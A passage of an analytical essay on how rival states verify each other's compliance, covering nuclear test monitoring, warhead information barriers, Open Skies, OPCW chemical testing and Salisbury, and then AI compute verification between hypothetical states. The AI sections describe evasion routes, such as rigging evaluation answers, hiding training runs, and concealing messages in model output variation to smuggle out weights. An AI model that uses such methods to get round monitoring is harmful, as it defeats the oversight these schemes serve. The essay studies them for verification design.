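The specialists had mostly changed their minds before the first joint test in August 1988. The Air Force panel accepted the need for a correction in 1977, the CIA lowered its estimates by 1986, and in May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. The specialists probably learned little from the experiment, but it gave officials who had dismissed seismology a result from the instrument they had championed.

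Politics may explain why those officials had held out. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. They quote Frank Gaffney, who had just left his post at the Pentagon and wrote that some in the government saw the limits of CORRTEX as a virtue. CORRTEX works only when the host announces a test in advance, so it is useless for policing a ban, and working on it took time away from pursuing one. Soviet motives were mixed too. A Foreign Ministry official told Paine that Moscow had stopped pressing for a ban because it did not want to offend Washington while it sought cuts in other weapons.

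Most of these accounts come from people who had taken a side. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Paine worked for NRDC, Evernden had championed the larger correction, and Hafemeister's department had lost the 1987 vote. The best independent support comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and so had reason to want testing to continue. Its statistical study, presented to the Senate in February 1987, found the Soviet tests consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

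This is a clearer case of unwarranted suspicion than any of the earlier military disputes. The government's estimates were too high, scientists had told it why, and the same method made American tests look just as much like violations. It is harder to say whether the cause was bias against a Soviet source or a wish to keep testing, though the split among the agencies suggests that policy mattered a good deal.

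The 1990 protocol to the threshold treaty let each side measure the other's tests when the planned yield was above 50 kilotons and inspect the site when it was above 35. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, along with a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, which passed 98 to 0 according to Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562* (1990). The threshold treaty entered into force on December 11. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test on October 24, so the Americans never used these rights on a Soviet test.

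### A network that gives no verdict

A complete ban needs a different kind of monitoring because a country that cheats won't announce its tests. In 1976, scientists from many countries began meeting in Geneva to plan a worldwide exchange of seismic data. They ran trial exchanges years before governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

The treaty's network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, according to CTBTO (2026), the organization in Vienna that runs it. It uses seismometers, underwater microphones, sensors for very low-pitched sounds in the air, and detectors for radioactive particles and gases. It can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to a CTBTO (2026) statement.

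The stations send their readings to a data center in Vienna, which passes the raw readings and its own analysis to every member. The treaty leaves member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Governments would hardly let an international body decide whether a rival had broken the ban. A member that distrusts the center's analysts can have its own analysts study the raw data. It still has to trust the instruments, but it does not have to accept anyone else's conclusion. The American quarrel with the UN's AI panel, which was meant to issue its own findings, suggests why being able to do this might matter.

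### Two tremors in June 2020

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American official, accused China of holding a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. The same day, Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. China called the charge groundless.

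On February 17 another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave more detail at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said the test took place at 9:18 Greenwich time and had a magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The evidence included a reading from PS23, a network station in Kazakhstan, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

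Floyd then said that the network had recorded two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. The coordinates he gave are in northwestern China, about 60 kilometers from each other. He said both events were far below the 500-ton level, so nobody could confidently judge their cause from this data alone.

*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese institute JIIA, sets Floyd's two statements side by side. They are compatible, because a station can record a tremor without anyone being able to tell whether an explosion caused it, but a reader could easily take the second as a retreat from the first. The first statement did sound more reassuring than the evidence justified. The network may well miss a test below 500 tons, so its failure to identify one is only weak evidence that none took place.

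A large explosion can also produce a small signal. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a bomb in a large enough underground cavity can produce a signal up to 70 times weaker than it otherwise would. Dando, an outside seismologist, told NPR that "we can't really confirm or deny" a test (Connecticut Public, 2026).

In the weeks that followed, the United States stood by its accusation, and China maintained that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. Beijing had some reason to suspect this, since DiNanno had brought up President Trump's announcement about nuclear testing just before making the charge. That motive is a reason to give the American interpretation less weight, but it doesn't affect the seismic reading, which the United States did not produce alone.

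The network did keep the two sides from arguing about what the instruments had recorded, whereas the alliances in Vienna never settled their dispute over troop counts. The American case used the same station data that Floyd described. The disagreement was about the cause of the tremors, which the treaty provides on-site inspections to investigate. Those inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of them, including the United States and China, have still not ratified it.

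## Which arrangements let rivals trust shared instruments, samples and inspectors?

Governments can share seismic readings with everyone because tremors are not secret. But much of what rivals want to check is secret and inside the host's buildings, so both sides have to accept the equipment that measures it there. The verifier may suspect that equipment supplied by the host gives false readings, while the host may suspect that equipment supplied by the verifier is a spying device.

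Arms-control engineers use "authentication" to mean assuring the verifier that an instrument's reading is genuine and untampered, and "certification" to mean assuring the host that the instrument reveals nothing beyond what the two sides agreed. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that either is fairly easy to achieve alone, but it is hard to achieve both with the same instrument.

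### Who handles the instrument last?

Each side wants to be the last to handle the instrument before it takes a measurement, a problem that MacArthur and colleagues summarize on a slide as "Can't both have it last". Foreign engineers might add a transmitter if they open the instrument again after the host has certified it, and someone could alter it overnight in the host's storeroom after the verifier has checked it. Once the instrument has measured something secret, the host will not let it leave, because its memory may hold the secret.

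Tests on known material can't rule out a rigged detector. Suppose a host builds one that works perfectly unless the operator holds the start button down for four seconds, which makes it show a pass whatever it is measuring. The verifier could test it a hundred times and find nothing wrong. Geelhood (2001) warned about hidden triggers of this kind in *Design Guidelines for Authentication* and argued that authentication requires complete openness about the hardware and software.

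Such openness is hard to get even when both governments want it. Kouzes, Hansen and Pitts (2002), in *Introduction to Methods Demonstrations for Authentication*, describe asking eight manufacturers for the detailed documents they needed to check ordinary components. Only two would consider a confidentiality agreement, and after four months only one agreement was in place. They add that many modern chips can be reprogrammed or replaced without changing how they look.

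In practice, the host's worry about leaks usually takes priority. According to MacArthur and colleagues, the host demands total confidence that no secret will leak, while the verifier settles for "appropriate" confidence in the reading. This makes some sense because a host cannot take back a leaked warhead design, while a verifier with a doubtful reading can look for other evidence. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range weapons, a verifier that brought its own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could examine it for eight hours, partly take it apart, and store it between inspections.

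### Random selection

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure in which neither side needs the last look. The two sides design the instrument together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The verifier randomly picks one for the measurement and one or more others to take home, where its engineers can dismantle them. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares, then test the chosen copy together on known material before using it. The host can let copies leave because they have never measured anything secret. The verifier gains assurance because the host had to certify the copies without knowing which one would be used for the measurement.

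Suppose the host makes ten copies of an instrument and rigs two of them to show a pass every time. The verifier picks one at random to use and three others to take home. If its engineers can spot any rigged copy, they will catch the host 53% of the time. The host succeeds only if the copy in use is rigged and the three taken home are clean, which happens 13% of the time. Rigging more or fewer than two copies would lower that chance.

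Suppose the verifier thinks the host is as likely to cheat as not. A single instrument supplied by the host would then have a 50% chance of being rigged. Choosing at random among the ten copies lowers that chance to 10%, and it falls to 9% once the three copies taken home are found to be clean. Most of the gain comes from the random choice, but that choice works only if copies are inspected at home, because otherwise the host could rig all ten. In the earlier example of Aldia's safety test, a drop from 50% to 9% would raise a reader's confidence after a pass from 61% to 77%.

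But the chosen copy still sits in the host's building, perhaps for months. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, say that random selection exchanges one problem for another, though people often treat it as a panacea. The verifier no longer has to inspect the instrument in a hurry on foreign soil, but it needs seals, cameras and records of who held what to be sure that nobody has touched the chosen copy since. They suggest building instruments from small modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to ship home, though modules that are too small are easy to lose track of.

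### Warhead plutonium behind an information barrier

The most ambitious attempt to satisfy both sides was the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs worldwide, looked for a way to check plutonium from dismantled warheads without revealing how either country built its weapons. This would let the two countries place surplus material under permanent inspection.

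Thomas Shea ran the IAEA's office for the project. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, says the three parties considered every available measurement method and found that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore agreed to use an information barrier, which measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer.

Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe how the instrument would work. A worker places a sealed container inside it. One detector records gamma rays, whose energies reveal which kinds of plutonium are present, and another counts neutrons, which help to establish the mass. A computer then answers three questions:

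1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as it is in weapons material?
3. Is there more plutonium than an agreed minimum?

The inspector sees only a yes or no to each question. Shielding stops radio signals from getting in or out, and the data lines carry data in only one direction. The computers have no hard drives, and the secret readings stay in memory that goes blank without power. If anyone opens a door during a secret measurement, a separate "watchdog" device cuts the power.

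The barrier that keeps secrets from the inspector also makes the machine's faults hard for anyone to find. American engineers built two prototypes, demonstrated in 1999 and 2000, and spent a lot of time hunting for intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, which gave no diagnostic information. An inspector who saw a red light could not tell whether the material or the machine had failed.

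Russia's weapons laboratory at Sarov built the next version, called AVNG, under a contract with American nuclear laboratories. It had an open mode, which displayed the full readings for material that was not secret, and a secure mode, which showed only red and green lights. A host could cheat with a machine that gave correct results in the open mode and false ones in the secure mode. To prevent this, the designers used two computers. One controlled the machine and received the signal that an item was secret. The other made the measurements and never received that signal, so it treated every item the same way. Correct readings in the open mode were therefore evidence that the secure mode was accurate too. A host might still have signaled to the measuring computer through the radiation itself, for example by putting a trace of an unusual isotope in the container.

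### Three days in Sarov

In June 2009 American observers went to Sarov to watch AVNG work, but they did not enter the room where it stood. They sat in a conference room with a telephone line to the operators, and each afternoon they watched that morning's video with Russian experts there to answer questions.

In the tests described in *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010), the Russians measured plutonium sources whose mass and composition both sides already knew. A 3.5-kilogram source of weapons grade turned all three lights green. One kilogram of the same grade was expected to fail only the mass test, which had a threshold of two kilograms, and one kilogram of a lower grade was expected to fail on both mass and ratio. The operators also tried an imitator that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. On the last day they disguised a known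 source as a secret item and measured it again in secure mode. They also opened a door during a secure run, hit the emergency stop and switched off the power. The lights were correct every time, and the machine shut itself down whenever it was supposed to.

The Americans needed some assurance that the video was genuine. Each morning they gave the Russians an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010, *AVNG Authentication Features*). They phoned the operators, asked them to smile and wave at the camera, and checked that the wave appeared at the right time. They also chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next.

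These tricks are good evidence that the recordings were fresh, but weak evidence of what was inside the machine. The Americans' confidence about its contents came mostly from years of joint meetings. They had seen the plans and test results, and they recognized all the components. But they chose only among plutonium sources, not among copies of the instrument, and they took no copy home. No one measured a real warhead part. Thron and colleagues say only that such measures add layers of confidence, and that authentication generally can't produce certainty.

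The two governments had lost interest well before 2009. New administrations in Washington and Moscow ended the Trilateral Initiative in 2002. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a summary of a Vienna seminar with Shea and the IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood, reports that the two governments called it a success and left each country to negotiate its own inspection agreement with the IAEA, which neither did. The two countries had disagreed about what to submit. The Americans planned to submit the plutonium cores of warheads intact, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA also failed to get Moscow's permission to negotiate.

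Better relations after the Cold War made the project possible. Both governments later turned to other things, and having a working instrument was not enough to bring them back. The project did build trust among the engineers, who kept meeting for seven years after the governments stopped. Friendly states have continued similar work. In June 2022 the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden tried out ways of authenticating data at an American weapons plant, but their cooperation can't show whether a rival would believe the result.

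### Flights over a rival's territory

In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. Moscow refused, saying the flights would amount to espionage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), Moscow also believed that the United States had more to gain.

The Soviet judgment was probably right. A closed country gives up more than an open one when foreigners photograph it, and before satellites, Moscow's secrecy was a military asset. That is enough to explain the Soviet objection without assuming they disliked the idea because an American had suggested it.

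President George H. W. Bush revived the Open Skies proposal in May 1989, and this time Moscow was willing to negotiate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation links the change to Gorbachev's policy of openness. But the offer had also changed, because both countries now had satellites and flights would reveal much less new information. The resulting treaty came into force in 2002 and let members fly over each other's territory with agreed sensors.

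Any member could also obtain the images from any flight for the cost of copying them, according to the online encyclopedia article *Treaty on Open Skies*. A small country with no satellites could therefore see far more than its own quota of flights would have shown. Because every member, including the country photographed, could examine the same images, none had to rely on another's account of what a flight had photographed.

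This sharing later caused conflict. The United States left in November 2020, accusing Russia of violations. Russia then demanded that the remaining members withhold flight data from Washington and let it keep flying over American bases on their territory. They rejected these conditions, as the Congressional Research Service reports, and Russia announced that it would leave too. Its departure in December 2021 left 32 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*.

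Russia's worry was reasonable, since most of the other members were American allies and the United States would have received pictures of Russia without opening its own territory. Giving every member access to the data works only while every member also supplies it. *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Sokov, 2021) places the collapse within the wider dismantling of the agreements that ended the Cold War, and traces falling American support back to the 2010s. Improved relations had made the treaty possible, and it did not survive in its original form after they worsened.

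### Samples that several laboratories test

Chemical inspectors have an advantage over warhead inspectors because they can divide a sample and let several people test it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the 1997 ban on these weapons, bases its system on dividing samples this way.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state's own staff take a sample while the inspectors watch. The state may keep a portion to test if it later says that someone contaminated the sample. If the inspectors need outside laboratories, they must use at least two. The OPCW calibrates and keeps the inspection equipment, and the inspected state may examine it on arrival and reject anything that does not match the approved description.

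According to slides by Atas (2026), the OPCW sends laboratories the real sample along with a control, which contains a chemical they should find, and a blank, which contains nothing of interest. It recodes the samples first, so a laboratory should not be able to tell which is which. A laboratory that reports a weapon in everything fails on the blank, and one that misses the chemical in the control fails on that sample.

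Any OPCW member state can put a laboratory forward, but the laboratory must pass tests before it is designated. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), it needs outside accreditation, must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests, and must have earned three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three. In March 2026 the list had 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including two each in Russia, China and the United States and one each in Britain and Iran.

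The grades don't appear to favor any bloc. In the second test of 2023, Britain's laboratory at Porton Down and one of the two American laboratories got a B, while both Russian laboratories got an A. Four laboratories on the list were under temporary suspension. The only ones with a C or worse on their recent record were in India, Japan and two NATO countries, Poland and Romania.

### Salisbury, 2018

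The system's hardest case began on March 4, 2018, when a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to identify the chemical. Russia denied responsibility.

OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) describes how its team took its own blood samples from the three victims, after checking their identities against official photographs, and collected material from contaminated places. The team also took portions of the samples that British officials had already gathered, to check Britain's analysis. Four laboratories examined the material, and the results confirmed Britain's findings. A classified version for member states named the chemical, but the report did not say who had used it.

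Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said that a Swiss laboratory had found another chemical, BZ, in the samples. He said NATO countries had stocked BZ and Russia had never developed it, according to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*. The laboratory could not answer him because, as Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) reports, its contract required it to leave any comment to the OPCW, which does not reveal which laboratories worked on a case.

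The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that two laboratories had reported an ingredient of BZ because the OPCW's own laboratory had put it in the control sample. He said it had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. The two laboratories were therefore right to report it.

Russia did not accept this. Interfax's *Russia to keep working with OPCW to clarify presence of BZ agent* quotes the Russian official Viktor Kholstov, who asked why laboratories that already had an OPCW certificate needed another test, and why the OPCW had chosen BZ as the control. His first objection is weak, because a certificate shows that a laboratory did well in past tests, while a control shows whether it is doing well now. His second deserved an answer, though he could have asked the same question about any control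 chemical.

Russia could have made a stronger complaint, which was that only the OPCW knew what it had put in the control. The OPCW does not show member states the laboratories' full reports, so Russia had to take its word. Before sending out the samples, the OPCW could have given several member states a sealed record of the control's contents, to be opened if a dispute arose. Russia also had no sample of its own to test, because the right to keep part of a sample belongs to the state that hosts the inspection, which in this case was Britain, the accuser.

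Russia's rejection is not clear evidence of bias, because a guilty government would have rejected the finding whatever it believed, and an innocent one might have worried about the purpose the finding would serve. But doubts about the accuser gave little reason to doubt the chemistry, since four laboratories had tested samples that the OPCW's own team had collected. More evidence followed that summer, when the same chemical poisoned two more people nearby and OPCW (2018) found it there at a concentration of 97 to 98%.

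### A proposal that only six countries supported

Before the results came in, Russia had proposed that it and Britain investigate the poisoning together. Joint work had helped in Sarov and in the nuclear test measurements of 1988, so the idea was not absurd on its face. Britain called it "perverse". The OPCW's council rejected the proposal on April 4, 2018, by 15 votes to 6 with 17 abstentions, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia’s proposals at OPCW*. The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails to Muster Support for Joint Inquiry Into England Spy Poisoning* (2018) reports that China, Azerbaijan, Sudan, Algeria and Iran supported Russia.

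Britain was a party to the dispute, but its objection was sound. Both sides in Sarov wanted the instrument to work, whereas a suspect who helps to run an inquiry can delay it, learn what the investigators have and refuse to sign the conclusion. Britain would presumably have objected to any suspect having that role, so this looks more like a warranted refusal than reactive devaluation. The large number of abstentions suggests that many governments did not want to take either side.

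Russia had also blocked an inquiry that could name culprits. A joint UN and OPCW body investigated who used chemical weapons in Syria until November 2017, when its mandate ran out after a Russian veto, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council rejects three proposed resolutions on the crisis in Syria* (2018). Attempts to replace it failed the following April. The network that monitors nuclear tests avoids this kind of dispute by leaving its members to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The chemical laboratories similarly identify the substance but not who used it. In Salisbury even the identification was controversial, because the substance pointed so strongly toward one country.

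### Inspectors from the other side

Inspectors can see and count missiles, which makes them easier to check than the contents of warheads. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles therefore relied more on people than on elaborate instruments. To carry it out, the United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988, which later did the same work for the START treaties on long-range weapons. The agency trained American inspectors, organized their visits and escorted Russian inspectors around American sites, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

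When inspections run both ways, each host has a reason to cooperate. If Russia keeps American inspectors waiting at a gate, the Americans can do the same to Russian inspectors the next week. Each side also learns from hosting how an innocent site can look suspicious, for instance because a locked room holds unrelated secrets. Under the first START treaty, inspectors lived near certain plants and could examine every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. New START dropped the permanent posts and relied on periodic visits and data exchanges. Wasil and colleagues think cost and greater trust may explain the change.

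The inspections followed political change. Gorbachev accepted strict verification before the first inspectors arrived, and their visits then gave both militaries years of practice in dealing with each other. A joint commission settled the disputes that arose under the first START treaty. But Russia stopped allowing New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the next February, citing Western support for Ukraine. It could do this without finding any fault with the inspectors. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's weapons limits, but each then had to judge the other's compliance mostly with its own satellites.

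### Neighbors who inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other for longer than any of the other pairs. Both had nuclear programs, and each had reason to wonder whether the other was working toward a bomb. On July 18, 1991, they set up a joint agency, ABACC, to check that both used nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

Brazilians inspect Argentine nuclear sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. In August 2025, ABACC (2025) trained twelve Brazilian inspectors on the cameras and other surveillance systems in Argentine plants. A government that doubts a report can ask its own specialists what they saw, and they have good reason to look closely. The IAEA also inspects both countries, so the rest of the world doesn't have to rely on two neighbors vouching for each other.

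The inspection system shared by Brazil and Argentina is busy and routine, which is probably a good sign. Kassenova (2017), in *Nuclear Safeguards in Brazil and Argentina*, counted 76 nuclear facilities under inspection in the two countries. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records 112 inspections in 2024 and 61 visits to check the design of facilities, all that the agency had planned.

Here too, reconciliation came first. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a history of the agency, traces regional discussions about inspection back to 1967 and describes ABACC as the culmination of a rapprochement that began in the 1980s. The two countries also had an easier task than Washington and Moscow because neither had nuclear weapons to hide, so there was less conflict between authentication and certification. But ABACC has probably helped the good relations to last, because a change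 of government in one country does not leave the other uncertain about its reactors.

### What the designs can and can't do

None of these arrangements began when the governments involved were at their most hostile. Open Skies was proposed 34 years before a Soviet leader accepted it, and regional inspection in South America was delayed for 24 years. Once governments were willing to cooperate, the design of each arrangement let officials rely on that cooperation, though they still had to take somebody's word.

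| Design | Whose word the parties still need | What made it work | How it failed or could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information barrier and random selection | The host's, that nobody has altered the chosen instrument | Joint design, and tests on known plutonium | The governments never agreed on what to submit. The host could tamper with the instrument after selection. |
| Open Skies flights | That of the crew, that the cameras worked as agreed | Every member could get the same images, and satellites had already reduced what there was to hide | The United States left, and Russia objected to sharing images with it |
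| Chemical samples | The OPCW's, about how it coded the samples and what the controls contained | At least two laboratories, and the same tests for all of them | An accused state with no sample of its own rejected the explanation |
| Missile inspections | The host's, about places that inspectors cannot visit | Each side was both host and verifier | Russia halted them over the war in Ukraine |
| ABACC | That of the two countries' inspectors | Reconciliation came first, and neither country had warheads to protect | Renewed rivalry, or concealment by both countries together |

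We can't tell from history how well such designs would work between open enemies, because open enemies seldom adopt them. Russia's chemical laboratories come closest to an exception. Russia rejected the OPCW's account of Salisbury in 2018 and invaded Ukraine in 2022, but both of its designated laboratories took the OPCW's test in 2025 and received an A.

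## Which of these designs could carry AI safety evidence between rivals?

AI is harder to inspect than a warhead. Plutonium in a sealed container does not change over a week, but an AI developer can alter a model in an afternoon, keep copies in several countries and run them on machines that also do ordinary work. AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because anyone who holds a model can copy it exactly, and two sides can then test identical copies as often as they like.

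### Doubts that even an ally would have

Readers of an evaluation report may doubt that the tested model is the one in use. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file, helps them check, because altering even one number in the model changes the code. Testers can record the fingerprint of the model they tested and later compare it with that of the model in service. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. But developers adjust their models often, and an honest update changes the fingerprint just as substituting a different model would, so the parties would have to agree on which changes require a new test.

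Testing the public version over the internet is no substitute. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest host might recognize the verifier's questions and rig the answers, and that a company's internal models never appear online.

Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do. A model that fails to plan a cyberattack in ten minutes might succeed with a day, better tools and a hundred attempts. In the earlier example, 20% of unsafe models passed the safety test, and a pass raised a reader's confidence that the model was safe from 50% to 82%. If hurried testing let 60% of unsafe models pass, a pass would raise that confidence to only 60%, even if nobody had lied. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is still young, so many important properties may remain hard to verify even after engineers solve the security problems.

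The hardest thing to establish is that the host has declared all its computing sites, because inspecting the known ones can't rule out others. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that the host did the work it declared, that this work met the rules, that the declared data centers did nothing else, and that there are no hidden ones. A host that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so a verifier that would catch 90% of violations in three of the tasks but only 30% of hidden sites has about a 30% chance of catching it.

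Borea would have these doubts even about a report from its closest ally, so the discount they justify doesn't depend on Aldia being a rival.

### One claim to check

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western scholars, discuss three complementary approaches in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Broadly, oversight-based verification relies on people who inspect and ask questions, proof-based verification on calculations that the verifier can check, and infrastructure-based verification on equipment in or around the data center. They add that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

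Suppose Aldia claims that it has carried out no training run above 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls such a limit a compute threshold and notes that an agreement must also specify which types of chip to track. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limits of this kind, enforced by chip tracking, in a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China.

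Suppose also that Aldia owns a million AI chips, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and that 100,000 of them are in its largest data center. That data center could reach the limit in 23 days, so Borea has to find out what the chips there have been doing. About 26,000 chips at a secret site could reach the limit in three months.

### Oversight by inspectors and staff

Aldia first declares its chips, data centers and large training runs. At this point Borea has only Aldia's word. Borean inspectors then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such visits immediately.

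The inspectors can look for hidden sites by tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory until somebody destroys them. If Aldia had moved 25,000 of its million chips to a secret site and inspectors asked to see 200 chips, picked at random by serial number, there would be a 99% chance that at least one was missing from the declared sites. Borea would have to trust the manufacturers' list of chips and be confident that nobody could copy a serial number onto another chip. Chips that Aldia bought before the list existed would be harder to trace.

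Counting chips shows only what Aldia could have done. A site with 6,000 chips could not reach the limit in a year, so a count alone would rule out a violation there if the site worked in isolation. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips could share one training run, and a count cannot rule out a violation at the largest data center. To learn what the chips there did, Borea's auditors have to read records that Aldia wrote.

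Employees can partly make up for this. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254, and it is hard to keep that many people quiet. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend interviews and formal whistleblower programs, which need no new technology. Borea would have to trust that Aldia's employees could speak freely. A careful cheater would use a small, closely watched team, which will become more practical as AI systems do more of the research.

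Oversight is the cheapest approach and the closest to ready. It would give Borea a fairly firm count of Aldia's chips, but any conclusion about how Aldia used them would rest only on a judgment about people.

### Proof by recalculation

In a proof-based check, Aldia saves copies of the partly trained model at intervals during each run, along with the code and data, and sends Borea only their fingerprints. If Aldia later altered these records, they would no longer match the fingerprints. Borea then picks segments of the run at random to be recalculated on computers that both sides trust. If the results match Aldia's records, Borea adds up the operations and compares the total with the limit.

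Borea now depends on whoever made the computers that repeat the work. If those computers use Aldian chips of the same type as the originals, a hidden flaw could make them confirm a false record. If they use Borean chips, small rounding differences mean the results will match only approximately, and Aldia could hide something within the allowed difference. Borea could also imitate Aldia's chips in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes on the order of 10,000 times as much computing.

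Aldia might also fake a run and use the time for a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues describe extra tests to catch such fakes, but list these tests among the unsolved research problems.

A purely mathematical proof would remove the need for shared computers. An article in Lawfare explains how one party can run agreed code on its private data and convince another that the result is valid without revealing the data. Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on sealed rooms for now and keeps such proofs as a backup for when they mature. Both could be right, because proving a small computation is much easier than proving a training run that lasts months.

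A more basic problem is that the records may be incomplete. Aldia can prove that a declared run used 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the limit, but Borea has only Aldia's word that there was no other run. To check that, Borea needs to know how much computation Aldia's chips did in total.

### Infrastructure in the data center

Power meters can provide an estimate of that total. If Aldia's chips used much more electricity than the declared work needed, or the declared work took suspiciously long, the chips were probably also doing something else. But the measurements are imprecise. If they could miss 5% of the work in Aldia's largest data center, a run hidden in that margin would reach the limit in 15 months. In a data center ten times the size, it would take 46 days, so the meters become less useful as data centers grow. Baker and colleagues say that small margins of error might require a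 device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that doesn't require either side to trust a processor the other built. The gateway would send fingerprints of a data center's traffic to the verifier through an optical fiber. A passive splitter, which divides a beam of light, would give the host a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so each side could check the gateway with its own equipment. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two.

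Nobody has built this gateway yet. Its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They also identify a serious leak. A model's answers vary slightly for technical reasons, and a host could hide messages in that variation. In the worst case, a data center with 200,000 chips could send 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Borea would also have to trust that the building had no other connection. The gateway checks only what goes in or out, so it would not directly reveal a forbidden model that Aldia trained and used inside.

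Scher and Thiergart have a simpler idea that suits this claim well. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions can work in small groups. Technicians could therefore wire the chips in groups of 128, with links between groups that are fast enough for text but too slow for training. At the speeds in this example, one group alone would need about 50 years to reach the limit. Borea wouldn't have to read any code, though it would have to trust the network equipment and the cameras monitoring it. But Aldia could not do permitted large training runs in that building, and better methods of training over slow links would weaken the check.

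Verification features inside the AI chips would give the closest view. A chip could sign a record of everything it computes, or show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers signals from servers in known places. But these features are also the hardest to trust. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers working alone with little money have repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' chips, and engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

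The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes attaching a second, simpler computer to each chip to monitor it. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote their report at the same institute, estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues propose narrow-purpose verification devices in data centers, along with a separate data center that both sides have checked, and consider this feasible within a few years. Most such estimates assume that governments want the system to work.

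### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over the H20, a chip it sold in China, because the regulator was concerned that others could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). It asked Nvidia for an explanation and "relevant proof materials", as Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone control them remotely. The US government had let Nvidia resume H20 sales only about two weeks before the summons, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

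The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, relied on statements by American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and by American experts who had reportedly described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It did not describe any test of an H20.

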